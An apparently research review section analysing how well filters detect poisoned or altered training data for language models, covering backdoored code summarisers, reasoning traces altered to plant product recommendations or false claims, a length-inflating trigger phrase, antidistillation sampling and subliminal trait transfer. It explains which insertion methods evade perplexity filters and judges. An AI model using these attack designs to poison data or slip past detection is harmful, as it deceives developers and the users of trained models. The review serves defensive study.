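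The threshold is a weak point in the method. Zhao and colleagues repeated the FreebaseQA tests on six other models and found that the best threshold ranged from about 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B to about 0.80 for Vicuna. On WebQA with Llama-2-7B, it was about 0.82. At a very low poison rate, a second peak may not be visible, and using the fallback value of 0.7 would then delete many clean samples.

The choice of layer also matters. When they computed the score in the middle layers instead, the automatic threshold often gave a recall of 100% and an F1 of 18.2%, which is what a filter gets by deleting every sample when a tenth of the data is poisoned. In one of these layers, the best possible threshold would have given an F1 of 95.4%, so the scores separated poisoned samples from clean ones, but the automatic threshold was in the wrong place.

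### Answer length as a possible explanation

GradSentry's scores may partly reflect length, because the poisoned answers in its tests were longer than the clean ones. Each poisoned answer is the genuine answer plus a clause inviting the user to click a link for more information. Wu and colleagues report average answer lengths of 4.8 to 5.6 tokens for the same datasets. The added clause has a comma, five words and a web address, so it is at least seven tokens long and more than doubles the length of a typical answer.

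Answer length alone could produce scores like the published ones. In the earlier idealised case, where every token adds its own direction to the gradient, a five-token answer scores 0.58 and a 12-token answer scores 0.90. The best thresholds for FreebaseQA were about 0.755, which corresponds to eight tokens. In that case, deleting every answer longer than eight tokens would remove the same answers as the filter.

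Answer length may also explain why the clean and poisoned scores overlapped most on WebQA. The prompts that Wu and colleagues used for this dataset ask for all the relevant answers in a list, and a clean list of several names could be as long as a poisoned answer. But FreebaseQA uses the same prompt and shows little overlap, so this explanation only works if long lists are more common in WebQA. Neither paper gives the distribution of lengths.

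The paper does not report a control for length, so length remains an untested explanation. One could add a harmless clause of the same length to some clean answers and see whether their scores rise, or compare the results with those of a filter that only counts tokens. Length may also be only part of the explanation, since the link is unusual in a trivia answer and every poisoned sample contains the same one.

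The 16 tests don't help settle this because they vary the response so little. The four triggers change the prompt, while the added clause stays the same. The test of an attacker who knows about the filter has a similar limit. Zhao and colleagues added harmless text to the prompts and changed how much of the genuine answer came before the malicious clause. GradSentry still caught every poisoned sample, but the clause remained intact, so the poisoned answers were still much longer than typical clean ones. Zhao and colleagues did not try poison designed to lower the score, and they claim robustness only against the attacks they tested.

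GraCeFul depends on the same kind of data. A fixed clause that makes up more than half of a short answer will dominate its gradient, whatever the reason it is there. At the end of a 5,000-token trace, the same seven tokens would be about 0.14% of the text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested RFTC on longer responses, many of them full sentences, but they deleted all data longer than 500 (they don't say whether this means words, tokens or characters). None of these experiments therefore tested text near the length of a typical reasoning trace.

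The high poison rates also make detection easier. The main tests of GraCeFul and GradSentry used 340 to 500 poisoned samples per dataset, all with the same ending. The textbook attack needed only ten altered traces, and merging the added content into each trace leaves no fixed sentence to detect.

### Spectral signatures on program code

Results from program code are less favourable. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* tested spectral signatures on models that write one-sentence summaries of Python functions. The poisoned samples all had the same false summary, that the function loads safely from disk. The triggers were a fixed piece of dead code (code that has no effect), randomly varied dead code, and variables renamed to suit each function. Poison rates were 1%, 5% and 10%, and without a filter every attack succeeded 100% of the time.

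The original filter uses a single direction, while later work on code used the top ten. The study varied the number of directions from 1 to 50, the model that supplied the vectors (CodeBERT or CodeT5), and the share of data to delete (10% or 15%). It tested nine attacks under each of the 28 combinations of settings, for 252 experiments in total.

The usual ten directions stopped the attack completely in four of the nine cases. In the other five, a different combination of settings lowered the attack success rate by a further 50 percentage points on average. (The paper reports six such cases and an average of 41.67 points, but its published success rates for the sixth are equal.) The largest improvement was for random dead code at a 5% poison rate, where the success rate fell from 100% with the usual settings to 4.3% with the best ones. At a 10% poison rate, the same attack still succeeded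 99% of the time with the best settings.

Averaged over the other settings, the attack success rate after filtering depended on the number of directions as follows:

| Poison rate | 1 to 3 directions | 10 to 50 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 75.9% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

The difference at 1% is very large, which the theory may explain. For the same distance between the clean and poisoned means, 1% poison contributes about a ninth as much variance as 10%. Natural differences between functions can then fill the first few directions, leaving the poison to show up only in later ones. The study also concludes that fewer directions work better at high poison rates, but the evidence is weak because the differences at 5% and 10% are smaller than the margins of error.

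When the filter succeeded at a 1% poison rate, it deleted 10% or 15% of the data, including at least 9% of the clean functions. A developer would not know the poison rate, and so would not know how many directions to use. The study suggests estimating the rate from the trained model's score on the downloaded dataset's own test split, because a high poison rate makes that score suspiciously good. This would not reveal a rate as low as 1%, which the study proposes assuming by default.

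The poisoned samples that the filter missed differed in length from those it caught, but the direction depended on the embedding model. With vectors from CodeBERT, the missed samples were longer at every poison rate (164 tokens compared with 126 at 5%). With CodeT5, they were shorter (44 compared with 59). Longer functions also tended to contain more renamed variables, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. It suggests that a result from one embedding model may not carry over to another, even for texts of the same length.

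Across all the study's experiments, the filter's recall had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with successful defence. The share of the remaining data that is clean was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.76. This makes sense if the remaining poison determines whether the attack works, since 90% recall leaves ten times as much poison at a 10% poisoning rate as at a 1% rate. The study recommends using the clean share to choose settings, but developers can calculate it only if they know which samples are poisoned.

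A smaller test used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a more recent model, with 1% poison. Raising the number of directions from 10 to 50 lowered the attack success rate from 25% to 12.5% for renamed variables and from 100% to 50% for random dead code. The attack with fixed dead code still succeeded every time. These round percentages suggest that the test used few cases.

### Poison that reads like ordinary data

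In nearly all these experiments, the poisoned responses share a sentence that is out of place. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, September 2026) tested detection on poisoned samples without such a sentence. The attacker contributes to a crowdsourced dataset so that the trained model will reveal other contributors' questions. Some of the poisoned samples are ordinary mathematics or programming questions with their answers. In the others, a user asks for a question on some topic and the reply is one of those questions. Each sample looks harmless, and the replies vary as much as genuine questions do.

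Furukawa and Oprea added 100 poisoned samples to 5,040 clean ones, a poison rate of about 2%. They compared three general text anomaly detectors, CVDD, DATE and SIK. CVDD did best, with an F1 of 0.378, but it missed most of the poisoned samples. It learns a few typical themes from the data and scores each text by its distance from them.

CVDD caught between 23 and 50 of the 100 poisoned samples while deleting relatively few clean ones. An F1 of 0.378 implies a recall of 23% if the detector deleted no clean samples, and higher if it deleted any. Most of the poison went undetected, so recall was also below 50%. At close to 50%, the detector would have deleted about 115 clean samples, or 2.3% of them. This is far better than chance, and a larger improvement over chance than the GPT-2 perplexity ranking achieved on film reviews.

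CVDD would probably not have stopped the attack, because at least 50 poisoned samples would remain after its deletions. With only 50, Furukawa and Oprea could extract 8.8% of the other contributors' questions almost word for word from a Qwen2.5-14B model, compared with 2.4% from a model trained without poison.

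## Experiments on long traces with content inserted by an attacker

The filters in the last two sections worked mostly on text so short that one planted clause could double its length. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 planted content in reasoning traces and checked how hard it was to find. They tried a perplexity threshold, a classifier of writing style and two language-model judges. None tried clustering, spectral signatures or near-duplicate detection on the traces, so we can only infer how well those methods would work from how the attackers built the poison.

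### Ten altered traces in s1K

The textbook attack was one of four that Chaudhari and colleagues ran on s1K, each with ten altered chemistry traces. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on an altered dataset, they asked it 100 new questions on the subject the attacker wanted to influence. The table gives the results for merged content.

| Planted behaviour | Subject of the test questions | Attack success |
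|---|---|---|
| Recommend a fictional chemistry textbook | Organic chemistry | 79% |
| Treat aromaticity as a property of benzene-like rings only | Organic chemistry | 43% |
| Recommend NordVPN | Online privacy | 69% |
| Claim that a VPN gives complete anonymity | Online privacy | 22% |

The base model showed none of these behaviours. The model that recommended the textbook did not recommend it in reply to any of 100 questions on other subjects, so a developer who spot-checks the trained model would probably miss the attack.

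Training also made the model better at reasoning. The version that recommended the VPN scored 51.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, up from 39.4% for the base model. It solved ten of the 30 AIME24 problems, up from six. The clean traces presumably account for these gains, because benchmark scores barely changed as Chaudhari and colleagues varied the poison rate from zero to 2%. A developer who also trained a model on a clean copy of the data would therefore see little difference between the two models' scores.

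### One perplexity threshold

Chaudhari and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on 100 poisoned and 100 clean traces. It removed 15% of the poisoned traces and 18% of the clean ones, and the two sets of scores overlapped heavily. On all of s1K, the same threshold would delete about 180 clean traces and one or two of the ten poisoned ones.

The difference is too small to show that poisoned traces have lower perplexity than clean ones. With 100 traces in each group, the gap of 3 percentage points has a standard error of about 5 points. The true TPR could plausibly be from 13 points below the FPR to 7 points above it. Even a TPR 7 points above the FPR would leave most of the poisoned traces in the dataset.

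Chaudhari and colleagues report only one threshold and do not name the model that computed the perplexities. The choice of scoring model made a large difference in some of the experiments on short text, so another model might separate the traces somewhat better. But we would expect heavy overlap when thousands of ordinary tokens dilute a short, fluent insertion.

### Appended and merged content

The two ways of inserting content, appending and merging, leave different signs of the attack. In one appended example, the model works on a problem about choosing a reagent, and then the text continues "Wait, Okay, the user is concerned about protecting their medical privacy". A complete second trace about app permissions and public Wi-Fi follows. The merged version includes a remark that chemists choose reagents carefully to protect a reaction and should protect their research data with the same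 care, and then returns to the chemistry.

Merging requires an extra model call for each trace, but the attack works at least as well. Both versions of the textbook attack succeeded about 79% of the time. For the false idea about aromaticity, merged traces raised the success rate from 34% to 43%.

Merged traces are also harder to detect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the consistency of each trace from 1 to 10, a cut-off that removed 14% of the clean traces caught 41% of the appended traces but only 18% of the merged ones.

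A judge can detect an abrupt change of subject that hardly affects average perplexity. Perplexity depends on how improbable each token is given the text before it, and only the first few tokens about medical privacy are improbable. After that, the scoring model assigns higher probability to words like "permissions" and "tracking". A judge instead compares each passage with the question. The last sentence about app permissions is as irrelevant to a question about reagents as the first one, and a judge can give a low rating because of a single irrelevant passage.

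Merging gives the inserted passage an apparent reason to be there. This works best when the passage is on the same subject as the problem. A mention of a chemistry textbook is plausible in a chemistry trace, and the judge had great difficulty telling those merged traces from clean ones. The merged VPN traces still received lower ratings than clean traces, even with the analogy to reagents.

### Chemistry compared with other subjects

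The results of the detection test are hard to interpret because the poisoned and clean traces covered different subjects. All the poisoned traces came from organic chemistry problems, while the clean ones came from physics, mathematics, biology and crossword puzzles. Any difference in scores could therefore be due to the subject, the poison or both.

These effects could also cancel out. The chemistry problems describe molecules in strings such as "Ic1ccc2ncccc2c1", which may be hard for a language model to predict. If those strings raised the perplexity of the chemistry traces and the fluent advice about textbooks lowered it again, the poisoned traces could end up with ordinary scores. The crossword traces might also have unusual perplexities. We therefore cannot infer from the result how much the insertion changed the perplexity of a trace.

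Comparing each poisoned trace's score with that of its clean original would have been better, because both answer the same question and the comparison would have removed the effect of the subject. The test of the judge also does not control for subject, and Gemini might rate clean chemistry traces differently from clean crossword traces.

The problem would be worse for a filter that uses embeddings, because embedding models generally separate chemistry from crosswords easily. On these 200 traces, a clustering filter could reach a TPR near 100% and an FPR near zero simply by separating the chemistry traces from everything else. In a real dataset, the same filter would probably place the altered traces among the clean chemistry traces. Anyone who repeats the experiment with clustering should therefore use clean chemistry traces for comparison. They should also keep the poison rate near 1% instead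 of 50%, because clustering depends on the relative sizes of the groups.

### What the untried filters might have found

No one has published results for these filters on the altered s1K traces, so what follows is inference.

Embedding-space clustering would probably miss the merged textbook traces, which are entirely about chemistry. It is more likely to catch the appended VPN traces, because their vectors should lie between chemistry and online privacy, where a dataset of academic problems may have few other traces. How far they lie from chemistry depends on the length of the added text, and the prompt that produced the VPN traces asked for a short chain of thought. If the addition makes up a tenth of the trace, the average vector moves only about a tenth of the way towards privacy.

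Spectral signatures would have a better chance on the chemistry traces alone than on the whole dataset, for the reasons given in the theory section. Filtering by subject would not help against the attack on programming data, where Chaudhari and colleagues spread 200 altered traces at random over many kinds of task. Training may help spectral methods, because the student learns to associate chemistry with the fictional book, so its hidden vectors may change sharply wherever the title appears. It is unknown whether that change would still be detectable after averaging over a whole trace.

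Counting short phrases looks more promising than comparing whole traces for near-duplicates, which would find nothing because the shared text is a tiny part of each trace. The model has to learn the title *The Organic Chemist*, so the poisoned traces have to repeat it, and even the abridged example of a merged trace contains it three times. The appended traces also share a stock transition. A developer who listed the phrases that occur in only about ten traces would have a good chance of seeing the title, although the list would also include the names of many real theorems and compounds.

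The same list would help little against the false claim about aromaticity, because an attacker can word the claim differently every time. In the programming attack, the attacker plants the library name "bs5" instead of the legitimate "bs4". A count of imported libraries would show the false name, but only a developer who recognised it as wrong would act on it.

The simplest check is to compare an altered copy of s1K with the original. The questions are unchanged, so the developer can match traces by question, even for merged traces that a language model has rewritten throughout. This check fails if the attacker builds a new dataset with no public original, which the threat model of Chaudhari and colleagues also allows.

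Zhao and colleagues designed GradSentry assuming that clean samples mostly reinforce what a model has already learned, so their gradients point in a few established directions. This assumption may not hold for reasoning data. Developers train on reasoning traces to change how a model works, and the traces in s1K evidently did that, so clean traces might have widely spread gradients too.

### Detours from one problem to another

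The attack by Foerster and colleagues, in which a trace switches from one problem to another, also used s1K but needed much more poison. They added as many as 210 such traces, fine-tuned Qwen 32B on the mixture, and tested it on 400 new versions of the problems.

| Poisoned traces added | Poison rate | Detour in the trace | Detour in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 60 | 5.7% | 10.25% | 3.25% |
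| 120 | 10.7% | 30.75% | 4.5% |
| 210 | 17.4% | 63.75% | 14% |

Thirty poisoned traces had no effect, although ten were enough for the textbook attack. Foerster and colleagues suggest that the clean answers weakened the poison. Each poisoned sample pairs a trace that switches to another problem with an answer that ignores the switch, so training on it may teach the model to ignore the switch too.

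Summaries of this work can overstate the attack's strength. A survey of attacks on reasoning by Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning*, lists the attack's success rate as over 80%. That roughly matches how often the trace ended on the wrong problem, counting only problems with a planted detour. The rate for final answers, which are what most users read, was far lower.

For their claim that natural errors hide this kind of poison, Foerster and colleagues rely on a judge. They asked DeepSeek-R1 to flag logical inconsistencies in 210 clean traces from s1K and in 210 poisoned traces from each of three sets of problems:

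| Traces | Flagged as inconsistent |
|---|---|
| Clean s1K | 43.9% |
| Poisoned: products of number sequences | 98.6% |
| Poisoned: overlapping intervals | 63.8% |
| Poisoned: subsequences of a list | 66.8% |

The judge flagged nearly half of the clean traces because wrong turns and roundabout reasoning are common in them. That supports the argument, but how hard the poison is to detect depends on how plausible the detour is. The planted claim in the number problems, that a factorial equals a product of Fibonacci numbers, is plainly false, and the judge flagged almost all of those traces. The list problems really are related, since one finds how many numbers to remove from a list so that the rest increase by first finding the longest increasing subsequence, which is another problem in the same set. A clean solution therefore also involves solving the second problem, and Foerster and colleagues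 had to check many of these traces by hand.

The wording of the instructions may also explain some of the false alarms. Foerster and colleagues asked for any break in the flow of reasoning, whereas Chaudhari and colleagues told their judge to accept reasonable branches and flag only irrelevant material.

The argument about natural errors could also apply to statistical filters. Clean traces that often change direction should vary more in perplexity and in their vectors, which would make a planted change of direction less unusual. But Foerster and colleagues did not compute any outlier scores. They describe using DeepSeek-R1 to sort the judge's one-sentence complaints into groups, but this did not test clustering the traces themselves.

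The groups had labels such as "incorrect calculations or conclusions" (42 complaints) and "incorrect handling of longest increasing subsequences" (35). Foerster and colleagues concluded that a developer would need to know the planted problems to tell which groups were malicious. The counts are also unreliable. They add up to 331, but the flagging rates imply only about 230 complaints from the 420 traces, so the model must have counted some complaints more than once or made up some numbers.

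A statistical filter might detect this poison more easily than the judge did. The 210 poisoned traces covered only a handful of problems, with the numbers changed each time, in a dataset of 1,000 otherwise varied questions. They should form dense groups in an embedding space, and many of the questions should be near-duplicates, even though Foerster and colleagues reworded each problem in 25 ways. Near-duplicate detection would target such groups, but a filter that removes isolated points could keep a dense group of 70 traces.

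The poisoned traces in the main runs also shared a short nonsense string placed just before the second problem. It made the detours more frequent, and without it the detour rate at the highest dose fell from 63.75% to 50%. A count of rare strings would find it at once, so an attacker would have to accept a weaker attack to avoid that check. Perplexity is less likely to help, because Foerster and colleagues had a model trained on clean s1K data write the poisoned traces, partly to match the style of the rest.

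### Traces made longer on purpose

Another attack targets the cost of running a model. *BadThink* (Liu, Li et al., AAAI 2026) trained models to write very long traces whenever a question contains an oddly worded request such as "Painstakingly reexamine your ratiocinations." Each poisoned sample contains the trigger, a long, empty preamble, the original trace and the correct answer. In one example, the trace grows from 310 tokens to 10,038. On MATH-500, the trigger made traces up to 17.6 times as long, and nearly every triggered trace was at least twice the usual length. The poison rates were high, from 10% to 40%.

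To measure how detectable the long traces were, Liu and colleagues described each trace by features of its style, such as vocabulary variety, sentence length and punctuation frequency. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to separate clean traces from triggered ones. Its accuracy was 66.67% for *BadThink* and 88.89% for a cruder attack that repeats the original trace several times, compared with 50% for guessing.

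These numbers show that repetition is easier to recognise than a fluent preamble, but they are weak evidence of how well a filter would work. The classifier learned from labelled examples of the attack, which a developer facing an unknown attack would not have. It also appears to have classified text that the poisoned model wrote after training, whereas a filter has to classify the training data.

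The test may have been very small too. Both percentages are exact ninths, which suggests a held-out set of perhaps 9, 18 or 27 traces. If there were 18, the classifier got 12 right for *BadThink*, and guessing would get at least that many right about 12% of the time. A low score on such a test would be weak evidence that the poison is hard to detect.

Simpler scores, such as trace length, might have done better. The listed features do not include length, although the attack changes it. If clean traces run to a few hundred tokens, a developer could remove every trace above 5,000 tokens and lose little clean data. The same rule would be useless for s1K, where clean traces are often that long.

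Near-duplicate detection should work even better, though this is also an inference, because the attacker puts the same optimised preamble in front of many traces. Suppose the preamble has 8,000 tokens and the original traces have 300 tokens each and nothing in common. If traces are compared by their runs of five tokens, any two poisoned traces have a Jaccard similarity of 0.93. The shared passage is almost the whole trace, whereas the textbook attack hides a short passage in a long trace. An attacker could avoid detection of this kind by writing a new preamble for every sample, but it is unclear how well the attack would then work.

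Liu and colleagues also say that perplexity could help detect the repetitive version, but they report no perplexity results. A language model predicts repeated text easily, so a developer would need to look for unusually low perplexity. A filter that deletes only high-perplexity traces would keep the repetitive ones.

### The missing tests of clustering and spectral filters

A search for 2026 preprints that test clustering or spectral filters on reasoning traces found none. One search cannot rule out such a test, but recent reviews of the field are consistent with this result. The overview in the July 2026 survey by Hu and colleagues lists 14 defences against attacks on reasoning, including further training and prompts that ask a model to check its own work. None is recognisably a clustering or spectral filter for training traces.

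*Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, April 2026) described defences against attacks on reasoning steps as "largely unexplored". Its method trains a model to recognise and ignore triggers rather than screening training data. Truong and Le compared it with ONION on attacks that insert a false step into the reasoning. With ONION, the false step still appeared in 64% to 65% of responses, compared with 87% to 90% without a defence. ONION also reduced accuracy on clean MATH benchmark problems from 91.4% to 82.3%. But ONION filtered the questions users sent to the model, so these results do not measure how well perplexity detects poisoned traces before training.

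A lack of computing power does not explain the gap. Training on s1K takes only a few hours, and computing a vector for each trace should take far less time. A researcher could reuse the published attack and add the clean chemistry traces that the perplexity test lacked.

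## Experiments on traces altered by the model that wrote them

The attackers in the last section edited existing traces, so most poisoned traces had a clean original and most of the dataset stayed clean. When a teacher model writes altered text from the start, the developer may have neither clean originals nor a mostly clean dataset. In antidistillation, a model's owner alters its traces so that student models learn less from them. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a trait of its teacher from text with no visible connection to that trait.

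### Antidistillation sampling

A company that lets users read its model's reasoning also gives competitors training data. To make that data less useful, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, changed how the teacher picks each token. The owner doesn't know which student a competitor will train, so a small proxy model stands in for it:

1. Compute the gradient g of the proxy's loss on a reasoning benchmark. Moving the proxy's weights θ along g makes it worse at the task.
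2. Save a second copy of the proxy with its weights moved a small distance h along g.
3. At each position in the trace, compare the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token: Δ = [log p(token; θ + hg) − log p(token; θ)] / h.
4. Add λΔ to the teacher's own log-probability for each token, and sample from the result.

A high Δ means that the worsened copy favours the token and, to a first approximation, that training on the token would raise the proxy's loss on the benchmark. The constant λ sets the strength of the effect.

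Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. At a strong enough setting, the student did worse than if it had not trained on the traces, while the teacher still got 70% of its answers right. Raising the sampling temperature, which also spoils the traces, harmed the student as much only when the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports a trade-off of about a 40% loss in student accuracy for a 20% drop in the teacher's on school mathematics problems.

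The method leaves visible artefacts because it adjusts every token, and Δ doesn't measure whether a token makes sense in its place, so only the teacher's own probabilities keep nonsense out. At a temperature of 1, a word 20,000 times less likely than the teacher's top choice becomes equally likely once its λΔ is 9.9 higher. In one published example, with the teacher at 82% accuracy, the solution reads normally except for a few stray words near the end, such as "beverage". At 71%, a trace begins with "XML-Rpc" and repetitions of "fiber", followed by a refusal to help with sales calculations and then a correct solution to the problem. At 28%, long stretches consist of fragments in several scripts.

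### DOGe

*DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) changes the teacher's weights instead of its sampling. It retrains only the last layer, which turns the final hidden vector into token probabilities. One part of the training loss keeps the answers correct. The other applies only to the reasoning and increases the KL divergence between the teacher's predictions and those of a proxy student.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one retrained teacher gained 1.5 points, while a small Gemma student trained on its output scored 22.7 points below the baseline. The baseline is unclear because Li and colleagues describe it once as a student trained on the unaltered teacher's text and once as the student before any such training.

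In principle, a perplexity filter should work well against this method. The expected loss of the teacher's text under the proxy equals the entropy of the teacher's predictions plus their KL divergence from the proxy's. Training that raises the divergence therefore raises perplexity under the proxy, unless the entropy falls by as much. A developer who scored the traces with a similar small model would be measuring almost the same quantity that the owner had increased. Li and colleagues didn't test a perplexity filter in their main experiments.

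The traces vary in how strange they look to a reader. Li and colleagues describe a typical case in which the trace stays coherent but has extra expressions of doubt and redundant checks, which clean reasoning traces also contain. They also describe a rare failure in which the trace mixes languages and contains meaningless words before reaching the correct answer.

### How visible the alterations are

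In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much the changes harm students and how visible they are. Their own method, TraceGuard, deletes sentences that contain plans, doubts or changes of course, which often begin with words like "Wait" or "Hmm". In a later version of the paper, the method is called TARS and uses the teacher's attention patterns to find these sentences. Both versions leave the final answer unchanged, so the teacher's accuracy stays the same.

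The table shows results for the earlier version on MATH problems, with the same teacher and student models that Savani and colleagues used. Llama 3 8B computed the perplexities.

| Traces | Perplexity: mean (standard deviation) | Embedding distance from the original | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.27 (0.65) | – | 66.9% | 20.9% |
| Antidistillation sampling, λ = 0.08 | 2.97 (0.94) | 0.51 | 60.0% | 16.2% |
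| Antidistillation sampling, λ = 0.13 | 2.72 (2.23) | 0.61 | 46.9% | 14.3% |
| TraceGuard, up to 10 sentences | 3.65 (0.91) | 0.20 | 66.9% | 18.2% |
| TraceGuard, up to 20 sentences | 3.85 (0.96) | 0.22 | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| TraceGuard, up to 50 sentences | 4.47 (1.27) | 0.27 | 66.9% | 15.8% |

Hartman and colleagues report averages like these rather than detection rates, but we can estimate how many altered traces a perplexity filter would remove. If the perplexities follow normal distributions and the threshold removes 5% of unaltered traces, the filter would remove about 23% of the TraceGuard traces with up to 10 deletions, 31% with up to 20 and 54% with up to 50. Over the same range, the student's loss grows from 2.7 to 5.1 points, so an owner who wants to do more harm has to accept traces that are easier to detect.

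The same estimate would be misleading for antidistillation sampling. Traces produced this way have lower average perplexity than unaltered traces, probably because many of them get stuck in repetition. A filter that removes high-perplexity traces would keep the repetitive ones.

The embedding distances are less useful to a developer, who doesn't have the originals. They also favour TraceGuard, because a TraceGuard trace is the original with some sentences missing, whereas antidistillation sampling writes a new trace for the same question. Two unaltered traces for one question would also lie some distance apart, but the table doesn't give that distance.

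Simple counts of repetition work much better against antidistillation sampling. In the later version of the paper, Hartman and colleagues call a trace degenerate if one token occurs at least ten times in a row or if more than half of its four-token sequences are repeats. At λ = 0.11, 59.5% of the sampled traces were degenerate, compared with 1.0% of unaltered traces for the same 2,470 problems. These percentages would be the TPR and FPR of a filter that removed degenerate traces. Removing traces that end in a loop would instead give a TPR of 51.0% and an FPR of 0.1%. Neither rule would detect TARS, which left 0.7% of traces degenerate after ten deletions.

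These rates apply to a strong setting that lowered the teacher's accuracy from 56.0% to 36.3%, a loss few owners would accept. A weaker setting might leave only a stray word or two, as in the 82% example, which a repetition rule would miss. The traces were also fairly short, limited to 2,048 tokens.

A language-model judge rated traces for MMLU-Pro, a harder test with questions on many subjects, on a scale from 1 to 5. Unaltered traces averaged 4.42, TARS traces with ten deletions 3.67, and traces from antidistillation sampling 1.89 or less. Ten deletions also multiplied perplexity by 2.2, and 30 deletions by 14. Yet students trained on these traces did about as well as those trained on unaltered ones, so an alteration can be easy to see and still do little harm.

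Hartman and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how detectable deletions can be. They assume that each token depends only on the m tokens before it and that every possible token has a probability of at least γ. Deleting k separate passages then changes the distribution of the text by a KL divergence of at most km·ln(1/γ). This limit supports making few deletions, but it doesn't guarantee that a filter will fail. With k = 10, m = 100 and γ = 1/1,000, the limit is about 6,900 nats, and a few nats can be enough for a nearly perfect detector. Choosing the sentences by their content, as TARS does, adds another term to the limit.

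### Filtering the altered traces

A developer can filter for quality without knowing what the owner did to the traces. Hartman and colleagues asked the teacher for four responses to each problem, preferred correct ones that weren't mostly repetition, and removed repeated text. With antidistillation sampling, this raised a Gemma student's accuracy from 5.8% to 9.2%. Keeping the longest correct response without removing any text raised it to 8.4%, so most of the improvement probably came from checking answers.

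The same kind of selection didn't help against TARS, and the student's accuracy fell from 9.8% to 7.8%. The drop may be partly chance, since each result comes from one training run. But a filter can only remove text, so it can't restore the sentences that TARS deleted.

Later training may repair some of the damage. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths to the traces used to train a small Qwen student, which also went through reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that such defences don't hold up well.

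### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. More than a year later, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment:

1. A hidden instruction tells the teacher that it loves, for example, pandas.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers.
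3. A program discards every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and keeps 10,000 of the rest.
4. A student trains on these replies. It starts as a copy of the same model, without the instruction.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal. They compare its answers with those of a control student, which trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.

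In many cases, the student names the teacher's favourite more often than the control does, although it was trained only on the teacher's numbers. The effect varies widely. When the instruction named Donald Trump as the favourite politician, a Qwen2.5-7B student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers instructed to favour them, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect.

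Cloud and colleagues also tested misaligned teachers and used code and chain-of-thought reasoning as training data after filtering out references to the trait. The replication covered only numbers and chess moves, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is in long reasoning traces.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that student models can also learn more complex behaviour from unrelated data. One student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. Backdoors also transferred, including through number sequences, though students generally scored lower than their teachers.

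### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

The theoretical explanation assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights. As *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises it, training such a student on the teacher's outputs will, under suitable conditions, move it in a direction aligned with the teacher.

A simplified version for small changes and squared error shows why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a vector Δ_T. On an input x, its output then differs from the starting model's by about JΔ_T, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. One gradient step of size η towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

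Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T.

The overlap between the two changes is Δ_T · Δ_S = η‖JΔ_T‖², which is never negative. This holds whatever the subject of x, so imitating the teacher on number sequences can also move the student towards the teacher's other traits. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

Recent papers disagree about whether transfer requires shared starting weights in practice. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it does, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* finds transfer even between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. Its students were base models, without the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant. Draganov and colleagues had already shown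 that preferences can pass between different companies' models through ordinary short answers. A developer therefore can't rely on a student from another model family to prevent transfer, though the effect may be weaker there.

Transfer also depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small added matrix, whose rank limits how much it can change the model. In one experiment, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, the figure was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* finds transfer without LoRA, so calling the effect an artefact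 of LoRA seems too strong.

### Looking for the trait in the data

In the replication, van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate number sequences written by a teacher with a trait from control sequences. Even with labelled examples of both kinds, the classifier scored a randomly chosen sequence from that teacher higher than a randomly chosen control sequence only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

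If we assume normal scores with equal spread, 53% means the two averages are about 0.11 standard deviations apart. A filter that deletes 5% of the control sequences would delete only about 6% of the others. But the averages of two datasets with 10,000 sequences each would differ by 7.5 standard errors, which is easy to detect. If the 53% is not itself noise, comparing whole datasets could reveal a shift that is too small to detect in any single sample.

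A better classifier might also find more. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work that traced the effect to tokens where teacher and student make different predictions. Excluding those tokens from training removed the effect. Finding them requires access to the teacher's predictions as well as its text.

### No clean majority

If one affected teacher wrote every trace in a dataset, the poison rate ε is 100%. The variance that a spectral filter relies on, ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², is then zero, so the filter can only rank traces by something else, such as subject. Clustering filters that treat the larger group as clean can fail once more than half of the samples are poisoned. A perplexity score is still meaningful for each trace, but deleting the 5% of traces with the highest scores leaves 95% of the altered dataset.

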